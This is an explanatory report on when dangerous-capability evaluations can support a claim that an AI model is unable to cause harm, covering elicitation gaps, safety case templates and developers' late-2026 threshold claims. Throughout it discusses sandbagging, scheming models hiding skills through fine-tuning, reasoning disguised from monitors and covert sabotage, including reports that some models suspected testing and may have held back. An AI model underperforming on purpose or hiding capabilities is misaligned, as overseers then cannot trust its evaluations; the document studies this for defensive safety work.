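# Showing That Capability Elicitation Was Adequate for an Inability Claim

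## Why a failed test does not show that a model is unable

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations. Some are sets of tasks that a computer can score; others have people work with the model and experts grade the result. The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which it has said it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, has thresholds named High and Critical. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

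When a model scores below the threshold, the developer may claim that it lacks the capability to cause the harm, even with no safeguards in place. This is an inability claim. Developers have good reason to make this claim, because a model that cannot write a working attack on a server needs no filter to stop it from writing one. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that anyone who uses capability evaluations to show that a system is safe already relies on such an argument, whether or not they state it.

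In outline, the developer first picks a risk model, which describes who might cause harm, by what means and against what target. AISI's example is a technical non-expert who uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for the easiest version of that harm, reasoning that a model that cannot manage the easy version will very likely not manage a hard one. If the model fails the tasks, the developer concludes that it cannot do them, and so cannot do what the real harm would require. A full safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe, has more premises, but the weak step here is the inference from "the model failed the tasks" to "the model cannot do the tasks".

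### One task and the ways to fail it

In an invented example, testers set up a copy of a small company's web server. Because of a flaw in the login page, a username longer than 64 characters spills into memory that the program uses for something else, and a carefully built username can make the server run an attacker's commands. A text file on the server holds a secret string, and the model passes if it returns that string.

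Suppose the model has the skill to do this. It could still fail for any of these reasons:

- Its safety training has taught it to turn down anything that looks like hacking, so it refuses after reading the first line.
- It has no debugger and can't see where the program crashes. Or it has one, but the tool cuts off long output and the memory address it needs is in the part that went missing.
- Its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write in one attempt, runs out when the exploit is half finished.
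- It gets one attempt. A model that succeeds one time in five will fail a single attempt four times in five, and it will fail ten attempts in a row about one time in nine.
- The instructions ask it to "assess the security of this server", so it writes a competent report on the flaw and never fetches the string.
- The server went down overnight, or the scoring program rejects the right string because the model put quotation marks around it.
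- It has the underlying knowledge but no practice with this sort of exercise, and a short round of further training would have fixed that.
- It recognises the exercise as a test and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.

A model that scores zero on a test may not know how to do the task, but other explanations are consistent with the same score. Only the first supports an inability claim.

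The first item is plausible. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Someone who ran the invented task on Fable might therefore record a zero that came from Opus 4.8. On the last item, the Help Net Security article reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. This does not show that they deliberately fail tests, but testers can no longer ignore the possibility.

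### Why success and failure differ as evidence

When a model retrieves the secret string in a hacking task, that one pass shows it can do the task, provided the testers have ruled out that the answer leaked into its training data or that they left the file where the model could read it without breaking in. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success gives a lower bound on what a model can do but a failure gives no upper bound, because nobody has a principled method for telling whether testers have drawn out the best the model has.

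When a model passes a test, evaluators don't need to show that they prompted it well. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report that relays The Guardian, describes a recent cyber test on a simulated company network that AISI's specialists spent five months building. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, obtained the administrator's encrypted password in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168. People can still dispute how far the result carries over to real companies, since the simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real one and had no security staff watching it. Even so, AISI thought the results more likely to understate the models' ability than to overstate it.

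A little probability makes the asymmetry exact. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model is capable, and let m be the chance that a capable model fails the test anyway, for any of the reasons in the list. An incapable model always fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is capable after it has failed is

p × m / (p × m + 1 − p).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that testers start with a 50% probability that the model is capable (p = 0.5), and the model then scores zero. If the testing was so careless that a capable model would have failed nine times in ten (m = 0.9), the probability falls only to about 47%. If the testing was so thorough that a capable model would have failed only one time in twenty (m = 0.05), it falls to about 5%. The score is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from m.

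When developers run hundreds of tasks, a model is unlikely to fail them all through bad luck. Running many tasks does much less to rule out a cause common to every task. A habit of refusal or a missing debugger can make a model fail a hundred tasks as easily as one.

### Elicitation and the gap

Elicitation is the work done after training to bring out a model's best performance on a task. It includes removing refusals, supplying tools and computing power, writing better instructions, training the model further on that kind of task, and giving skilled people the time to do this. Under-elicitation is testing that leaves the measured score below what the model could achieve. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score the model would reach with more or better elicitation.

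A test score can fall far below what a model is able to do. Barnett and Thiergart describe the case of GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. In the original test, the model exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, the type of flaw in the invented example. Project Naptime later ran the same model in a new scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The score rose to 71% with one attempt per flaw and to 100% with several. The original test therefore understated the model's ability by at least 66 percentage points, or by 95 if repeated attempts count.

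A measured score supports an inability claim only if the score plus the gap stays under the threshold. Suppose a developer had set its threshold at 50% on this benchmark. A score of 5% would have supported the claim if the developer had good grounds to think the gap was no more than 10 points, because the model could then reach at most 15%. With a gap of 66 points, the model could reach 71%, so the same score would not support the claim. Testers can't determine the gap from the test itself. They see it only later, when someone elicits more capability, and even then they see only the part that has closed.

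GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and it depended heavily on its scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that later models may need less scaffolding, though they call this prediction very uncertain.

Inability claims can probably still be supported in some cases where the concern is misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart grant that testers only have to find what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do. Testers may have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training, and they can likely outdo amateurs. They are much less sure to outdo a state with its own experts, and they lose most of their advantage if the model's weights leak or the developer publishes them. None of this helps when the concern is that a model might act harmfully on its own, since it may make better use of its abilities than any tester managed to.

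AISI is more hopeful, at least about weak models. It considers the inability argument a good one when capabilities are low enough, but wants confidence in it to fall as results approach the threshold. This seems right, because only a wide safety margin can absorb, within reason, a gap of unknown size between measured and actual capability. AISI's position also fits what has happened to developers' claims as their models have improved.

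### The claims that developers still made in late 2026

Developers began to retreat from some of these claims in 2025. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (the document of test results that accompanies the models) records that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave meaningful help towards biological weapons, so it released the model under stronger safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence" of the capability. Both companies had stopped claiming inability, without claiming that their models could do the harmful thing.

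The main documents on the position at the end of 2026 are Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), its card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (9 November 2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which covers the models Astra and Sol.

| Developer and field | Capability it accepts | Inability it still claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | Help with known weapons (CB-1) | Help with novel weapons (CB-2) |
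| Anthropic, cyber | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Fully autonomous operations with novel methods (Tier 2) |
| Anthropic, AI research | Doubled pace of progress, expected with future models | Doubled pace of progress from Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High | Critical |
| OpenAI, cyber | Critical, the top level | None at the levels it tracks |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | High, for GPT-6.2 Astra | High, for GPT-6.2 Sol |

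In cyber, OpenAI's inability claim failed within a month. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that a model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. It can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them in many well-defended real systems with no human involved, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had stayed at High, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by SecurityBrief Asia. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra. By 3 September, it had designated the model Critical, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

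Anthropic still reports seeing "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying that it cannot. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic also places Mythos 5.2 below Tier 2, and asks what result would have changed the company's mind.

In biology, both developers have stopped claiming that their models fall below the lower capability threshold, but still claim that they fall below the higher one. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's policy, describes CB-1 as significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using known weapons. For CB-2, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the policy previously referred to assisting moderately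 resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the recent change a clarification, but to an outsider the new threshold looks harder to reach, which would make the inability claim easier to maintain.

Anthropic bases its claim about Opus 5.5 partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not overcome several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in it. For Mythos 5.2, thezvi quotes results from an exercise with expert teams. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which Anthropic blames on persistent failures of judgment, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. But the teams also ran into significant operational problems, which Anthropic says had to do with the product and its tools and did not necessarily come from the model. The scores alone can't show how much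 the tools contributed to the poor results.

The evidence for OpenAI's remaining biology claim is also mixed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step change in biological capability, even though the tests included a variant with the biological safeguards removed. Another outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Thezvi suspects that the model recognized that it was being tested and held back. This guess about motive is based on conflicting scores, which different tests could produce for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI says it is beginning to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold.

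The claims about AI research are the shakiest. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated no model in that family High for self-improvement, but by November GPT-6.2 Astra was at High. Anthropic's threshold is met when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. No single task can test this, so the company has to estimate a rate. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that one day later, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

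Zinner considers the two statements compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. thezvi rejects the first, citing an estimated speed-up of 1.88 times with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The objection seems right, because an interval that contains the threshold can't support a confident claim to be below it. Outside evidence also supports the objection but doesn't settle the matter. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, believed that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled in a year and that AI help explained much of this, though its own staff partly disagreed.

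Google has moved in the same direction. According to thezvi's summary in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety assessment of the model could not rule out that it had reached various thresholds.

A developer that has given up an inability claim has to rest its case for safety on safeguards, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accordingly describes layers of monitoring, containment and access control. AISI expect arguments from safeguards to still rely on some inability claims, for instance that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) leads its argument about misaligned models with such a claim, that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to do harmful things unnoticed. According to thezvi, Mythos 5.2 was better at this than its predecessors, though in Anthropic's judgment not by enough to undermine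 the argument.

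## The argument that elicitation was adequate, step by step

A safety case argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and that carmaking, healthcare and other industries have since adopted it. They complain that safety cases for advanced AI start too late. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. An inability argument resembles inferring an aircraft's safety from its test flights, so it depends heavily on how good the tests were.

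Safety cases often use a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. They start with a broad claim, such as "this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and use arguments to break it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also list defeaters, which are ways the argument could fail.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, used this notation in *Safety case template for frontier AI* to lay out an inability argument for cyberattacks. One branch of the argument deals with elicitation.

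### The elicitation branch of the cyber template

The branch begins next to C7.1, a claim about a test result. In the example, the system did not score above the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of experience, on a set of tasks about software flaws. The score sheet supports this claim once a second reviewer has checked it for errors. To draw a conclusion about ability from this result, the developer also needs C7.x, the claim that the testers did not under-elicit.

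Goemans and colleagues split C7.x into two claims. C8.1 rules out "prosaic" (ordinary) under-elicitation, in which the testers did not work hard or well enough, and C8.2 rules out sandbagging.

They define ordinary under-elicitation as effort that falls short of what the threat actor in the risk model could foreseeably manage. In their scheme, a technical non-expert has several weeks and up to $1,000, while a well-resourced state has years and between $10 million and $1 billion. Tests that are adequate for a claim about the non-expert could therefore be inadequate for one about the state.

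The template offers three kinds of evidence:

- **E8.1** is indirect evidence about process. The testers followed outside guidelines, such as METR's, and the company passed audits of its quality management. The AI Security Institute has a checklist of best practices for its own elicitation work.
- **E8.2** shows that the testers kept up with the field, by watching leaderboards and technical forums for methods that get better results out of similar models.
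- **E8.3** is supervised fine-tuning. The testers train the model on demonstrations of the task done successfully, then measure it again. This counts towards both C8.1 and C8.2, since training can supply practice the model lacked and can also make a hidden skill harder to keep hidden.

Goemans and colleagues also want testers to write up the elicitation and give the report, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent reviewers.

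Goemans and colleagues set three defeaters against this evidence. D8.1 is that testers see only the improvements other people disclose, and some people have reasons to keep theirs private. D8.2 is that a sophisticated attacker may have better training data, such as a state's private database of vulnerabilities. The testers' demonstrations might also suit the model badly, or the training might not carry over to new tasks. D8.3 is that a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own goals, might keep its skill hidden through fine-tuning. They think this would require a sudden jump in capability, and they suggest watching the trend across a family of models for signs of one. To deal with private improvements and private data, they suggest setting conservative thresholds, so that somewhat better performance in the real world is still not dangerous. They give no defeater for E8.1, which is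 odd, because a team can follow every guideline and still get a poor result.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how likely these defeaters are to hold up. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts such as economists and futurists and revise their estimates over several rounds. The panel gave D8.1 a 62% chance, D8.2 73% and D8.3 19%. These figures are weak evidence because copies of one model share the same blind spots. The low figure for scheming also shouldn't reassure anyone about the much stronger models of late 2026.

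The last claim in the branch, C8.x, is that ordinary under-elicitation and sandbagging are the only key sources of under-elicitation. Goemans and colleagues assume this without giving evidence. Elsewhere they also assume that conventional and novel cyberattacks together cover all attacks, but that is true by definition, because "novel" just means "not conventional". Under-elicitation could have a source that is neither ordinary under-elicitation nor sandbagging. Suppose that six months after release someone invents a way of prompting that doubles the model's score. If nobody could have foreseen it, the testers' effort was not deficient by the template's definition, and the model did not sandbag. C8.1 and C8.2 would both be true, but the measured score would still be far too low.

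### The argument as seven premises

Feakins and colleagues object to another part of the template, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why that evidence is enough. C8.1 seems to have a similar weakness. Guidelines, leaderboards and fine-tuning results are all relevant, but a reader can't tell from them what exactly has to be true for elicitation to count as adequate. Seven premises make it explicit:

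1. Refusals and other safeguards did not hold back the version that the testers used.
2. The model had suitable tools.
3. The model had enough computing effort.
4. The testers trained the model on the task, wherever the relevant actor could do so.
5. The model was not sandbagging.
6. The remaining failures are real, and more effort had stopped helping.
7. The testers had the skill, time and motive to succeed.

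If all seven hold, the measured score should be close to the best that the relevant actor could get from the model.

Goemans and colleagues mention nearly all of this somewhere. They want testers to keep revising prompts, scaffolds and training on a development set until the testers see no more spurious failures and the returns diminish. But they mention the computing budget mainly in a definition of realistic conditions, and motive only in an earlier branch, as a reason why testers might pick tasks that the model does badly on.

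Unlike the other premises, the premise about the testers helps interpret a team's report that more effort had stopped helping. Mediocre testers can obtain an accurate score, but such a report could mean either that the model had reached its limit or that the team had run out of ideas. The team's skill and motive are often the main reason to believe that the model had reached its limit.

Testers can measure part of each premise and have to judge the rest.

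| Premise | What testers can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards in the way | How often the model refuses | Whether it holds back without openly refusing |
| Suitable tools | Scores with and without each tool | Whether a better tool exists that nobody tried |
| Enough computing effort | Scores as the budget grows | Whether scores would keep rising past the largest budget |
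| Training on the task | Scores before and after training | Whether an attacker would have better data |
| No sandbagging | Signs of intent in what the model writes, and gains from training | Whether it could hide its intent or resist the training |
| Real failures, no further gains | Causes of failure in the transcripts, and gains from the last round | Whether a new approach would help |
| Capable, motivated testers | Hours, experience and how the company pays them | Whether these people were good enough and wanted to succeed |

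Testers can measure only what they tried, so their judgements are mostly about what they didn't try. Even an inability claim supported by many measurements can depend on someone's opinion that no better tool was available. The premises about sandbagging and about the testers depend on judgement the most. For tools, computing effort and training, testers can at least vary one thing and see whether the score changes.

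### Why one false premise is enough

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which will let anyone train it further. It hires an excellent team to test the model's hacking ability. The team gets a helpful-only version, which follows instructions without having been trained to refuse harmful ones, along with good tools and a huge token budget. The testers read every transcript and stop only when a month of further work on prompts and tools brings no improvement. The model solves 8% of the tasks, below the threshold of 20%. But the team does not train the model on hacking. After release, a criminal group trains it on a few hundred worked examples, and it solves 35%.

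In this invented case, only the premise about training was false, but the conclusion was still wrong. Neither a budget ten times larger nor another month of reading transcripts would have revealed the problem.

If a premise is false, the tests no longer give a good reason to think the model is incapable, though it still might be. In the method that Barrett and colleagues use, a defeater that holds up leaves the claim it applies to unsupported, along with every claim above it, up to the claim that the system is safe.

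The same point applies to degrees of confidence. If testers are certain of six premises and 60% confident that the model was not sandbagging, they can be at most 60% confident that the whole argument holds. Small doubts also add up. If testers are 95% confident in each of the seven premises, and the premises are independent, they can be only about 70% confident in all seven (0.95⁷). The premises probably aren't independent, because weak testers are also likely to build weak tools and stop too early. Without assuming independence, the figure could be anywhere from 65%, if the seven 5% doubts never overlap, to 95%, if they overlap completely.

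Barrett and colleagues did this calculation in reverse for a different branch of the template, about how quickly a developer could detect a novel attack and take the model offline. That branch also had seven components. To be 95% confident in the whole branch, they would have needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, which they thought would be extremely difficult to reach.

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantified confidence and one had a positive view. One reason for suspicion is that splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the product of their probabilities, even when the testing is unchanged. The arithmetic is probably more useful for finding the weakest premise, and so deciding what to work on next, than for producing a final figure.

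It may also be too strict to treat each premise as simply true or false. A missing tool may lower the model's score by only a point or two, which a safety margin would cover. But training on the task raised the score by 27 points in the example, and there is no obvious limit on how much sandbagging could lower it, since a model that can hide part of a skill might be able to hide all of it.

### When the risk comes from the model itself

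Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) consider scheming models in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. Testers have no attacker to compare themselves with, so they must either elicit performance close to the model's maximum or know how to extrapolate to that maximum from the measured score, for instance by using the record of how elicitation techniques have improved over time.

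Balesni and colleagues count the absence of sandbagging as part of sufficient elicitation, and they propose three ways to argue for it. First, testers can argue that the model isn't capable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires, but this is circular when the test measures those same abilities. Second, they can monitor what the model writes as it works for signs that it intends to underperform. Monitoring is much weaker if the model can disguise its reasoning, and Balesni and colleagues think testers currently couldn't rely on it if the model could reason without writing anything down. Third, testers can try to prevent sandbagging, mainly by fine-tuning the model on examples of the best possible behaviour on very similar tasks.

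Fine-tuning relies on its own assumptions. The model must be unable to resist the training. The examples must come from a source at least as capable as the model, so examples collected from a model that was already sandbagging would be useless. They must also suit the model. Balesni and colleagues imagine a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations. If the examples show only exact mathematical solutions, training will steer it away from its better method. Long tasks are also difficult because each step can lead the model away from the situations in its training examples. Balesni and colleagues consider it an open question whether an advanced model could detect this and go back to underperforming.

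They also suggest testing models at regular intervals of general ability. If a larger model does no better on a dangerous task than a smaller one, testers should investigate why. This check assumes that the ability grows predictably from model to model, but some abilities appear to emerge suddenly.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, find it unclear how anyone could justify assuming full elicitation for a model acting on its own, though they again allow that it may be possible for misuse. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts to review the justifications. If a developer can't justify its assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart would allow conclusions only about how the model did on the specific tests it took. For high-risk systems, they would stop development unless reviewers judged that the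 assumptions held "with very high probability". An argument with seven premises, each 95% likely to be true, would probably not meet that standard.

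## How much elicitation is enough: the rival standards

Several of the seven premises contain words such as "suitable" and "enough", so a developer has to decide what its testing must match before it can check them. A token budget large enough to imitate an unmotivated student is far too small to imitate an intelligence agency. The choice can change the result a great deal because, according to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, elicitation techniques can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

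There are four main standards:

- Under actor-matching, testers have done enough once they have put in as much skill, time and money as the attacker in the risk model could. Goemans and colleagues use this standard when they define ordinary under-elicitation.
- Under the best-methods standard, testers apply the best known techniques until none of those left promises a large gain, whoever the attacker may be. In its 2024 protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR puts this as a question: could another team "rapidly and predictably improve" the score?
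- Under the worst-case standard, testers try to bound what anyone could ever get out of the model, including with methods that nobody has invented yet.
- Under the model-behaviour standard, testers try to bound what the model might do by itself after release, when nobody is trying to bring anything out of it.

### Standing in for people and standing in for the model

Actor-matching, best-methods and worst-case testing all concern how much a person could get out of a model. The model-behaviour standard concerns what the model might do even if no one is trying to elicit it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Josh Clymer, Redwood Research, 2025) calls the two kinds of testing human-bounding and generalization-bounding elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or interacting with it. Generalization-bounding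 elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model might do if something in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour. Testers use much the same techniques for both, such as prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning.

In both jobs, the developer replaces the person or model it doesn't trust with a "bounding adversary", which has to be at least as dangerous as whatever it replaces. The developer uses a red team to play the part of a human attacker, and replaces the model with a version that behaves as badly in the test as the real one might in deployment.

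Clymer illustrates the human case with a red team of 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all the likely lone attackers combined, and each contractor is probably more skilled. To decide whether the elicitation was adequate, the developer mostly has to compare the two groups' labour and skills. Outside researchers may later publish better ways to fine-tune or scaffold the model, but the contractors can read the same papers as the terrorists, so they should keep up.

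The comparison also depends on how long each group works, so headcount alone doesn't establish it. If the contractors work for four weeks, they put in 400 weeks of work between them. Eight attackers working full time for a year would put in slightly more. The example probably still holds, because the attackers would be less skilled and most lone attackers won't work full time.

Clymer limits the argument to what he calls stationary deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. If elicitation methods improve after release, the developer needs a substitute for everyone who might improve them, and he doubts that any developer could produce one for "the entirety of the ML research community". He suggests forecasting the improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can respond to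 a bad result.

Testers also have to list the reasons why a model might do worse in the test than in deployment, and rule them out, because counting people doesn't account for the model's own behaviour. Sandbagging is one reason, and Clymer also lists an aversion to harm that survives helpful-only training and a habit of imitating people. For example, a model asked to fool a detector of harmful behaviour may write what a person would write in reply, without working out how to beat the detector. Training a model to follow all instructions will probably remove a habit that shows up throughout the training, but is less likely to remove one that shows up only in a few strategically important tests.

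### What developers have committed themselves to

Developers that state a standard have mostly chosen some form of actor-matching. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) collects their wording. OpenAI aims to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors" and adjusts its testing to the access it expects them to have. Meta wants to model "competent, incentivized adversaries", taking into account their money, computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. Microsoft would extrapolate from the resources it used for elicitation to those that actors have, so it need not use as many itself.

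AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's view that any one-time elicitation gives a lower bound on a model's capability. A lower bound can't support an inability claim by itself.

Actor-matching is only as precise as the description of the actor. Some policies name only "terrorists", and others name a type of harm but no actor. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that the less a developer specifies the actor, the less anyone can check whether its testing was realistic. One example is the choice of k in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass@5 is about 10% and its pass@100 is about 87%. A developer that hasn't decided how many attempts its attacker can make could defend either figure.

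In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider requiring testers to exceed a threat actor's quality-weighted effort, roughly the amount of work adjusted for how good it is. They think this standard is probably too conservative and that the right amount of effort is an open question. They acknowledge that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer. When they test safeguards, they compensate for this by giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences.

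Barnett and Thiergart disagree with Shah and colleagues, holding that evaluators of misuse must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. The disagreement probably depends on how quickly extra effort stops producing gains. Testers can do less than attackers and allow for the difference only if the gains level off, so that an attacker who spends ten times as much as the testers gains only a few points. The view of Shah and colleagues therefore needs evidence of diminishing returns, and a developer that relies on this evidence is in effect using the best-methods standard plus a safety margin.

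Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" (inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering). The aim is to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model, given the threats Google has identified. This is sensible because an attacker will use a complete system, not a bare model. But "appropriate" doesn't specify how much elicitation testers should do.

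Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes actors quite specifically. In its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, a basic technical background means, for example, an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, its example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. A developer could assemble a test team to match that description. Anthropic is less specific about tests, and writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry instead require a strong argument for safety. This leaves room for better methods, but Anthropic admits that developers may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment.

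*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, including whether the company justifies its elicitation as comprehensive enough to match that of potential threat actors.

| Company | Score for justifying its elicitation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 | 50% |
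| Amazon | 25% |
| xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% |

The seven companies that scored above zero are the same seven whose policies cover elicitation, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI scored highest for describing several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers but gave no numbers. The scores predate the current Anthropic and Google documents. They also measure what a company has written, so a company with excellent wording could still test badly. The criterion assumes actor-matching, so it gives no credit for trying to bound the model's own behaviour.

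The wording may come to matter in law, because a court would probably struggle to find that a company had broken a promise to use "appropriate" scaffolding. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and as Stelling and colleagues explain, developers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for risk management. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though what counts as a violation is unclear.

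### Hard cases

Actor-matching works best for a novice who uses a model on the developer's servers. Goemans and colleagues give this novice a few weeks and up to $1,000, which any professional team can exceed. The AI Security Institute notes that actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A novice is likely to be weak in all three. Someone who can't tell a working recipe from a plausible wrong one gains little from generating fifty recipes. Best-methods testing would overestimate what a novice can do, which is safe but may be expensive. The worst-case standard makes little sense here, since methods that appear in five years don't matter if the developer will retest or retire the model before then. Microsoft has committed to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, according to Stelling and colleagues.

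A state with private data is much harder to match, because testers don't know what it can do. Information about a state's best capabilities is classified, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, and public information supports only limited guesses. The best-methods standard avoids the need to guess, but it covers only the best methods testers know, and they still don't have the state's data.

States may have little reason to bother with a weak model, since they already employ experts. Barnett and Thiergart expect this to change if a model offers new abilities or large savings, because a state may then invest heavily in elicitation. An inability claim that covers states is therefore most believable for models that no state would want. For stronger models, a developer could make a narrower claim about a team of good graduates with millions of dollars, like the one Anthropic describes, and concede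 that the claim doesn't cover a major intelligence service.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the difference between what novices and experts can get from it starts to disappear. A novice no longer needs to know how to fine-tune the model, because someone else can do it and upload the result. Testers who matched only the novice's own skill would therefore underestimate what a novice could do with the model.

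The worst-case standard is the right one in principle for open weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model if someone finds a better method. But no team can meet it, for the reason Clymer gives about the research community. A developer can instead test against a limited attacker, as OpenAI did when it defined a low-resource attacker for its open-weight gpt-oss models, or use the best methods and add an allowance for later ones. METR suggests such an allowance for further fine-tuning that outsiders might do. Either approach can be reasonable, but neither supports the claim that nobody will be able to do this with the model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Minimax have largely not disclosed publicly which actors they consider.

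Google makes a good argument about AI research ability in models used only inside the company. It usually has to be cautious when it assesses risk, because other groups may put far more effort into eliciting a skill than it puts into the assessment. But Google doesn't expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it can in effect treat its daily work as the elicitation and look at how much its models have sped that work up. Clymer gives another reason to trust this evidence, which is that a model hiding its research ability in general would have to overcome the efforts of many engineers trying to make it better at research.

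The argument doesn't extend to every skill. Engineers don't normally try to get a model to plant flaws in the company's code without anyone noticing, so their ordinary work won't show how good it is at that. For this skill, developers need the model-behaviour standard. Anthropic says that as the risk of such sabotage becomes harder to rule out, the case against it will probably include, among other things, capability assessments showing that models can't carry out irreversible sabotage, which generally means sabotage that goes unnoticed.

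A model used only internally can still face human attackers. A thief may steal the weights, and for its threshold on automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers consider malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive. Such an insider might be able to fine-tune the model as freely as any tester, so the developer would need to test the model as though its weights had already been stolen.

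### The safety margin

Under any standard, testers may fail to elicit some capability, so developers keep a safety margin between the measured score and the threshold.

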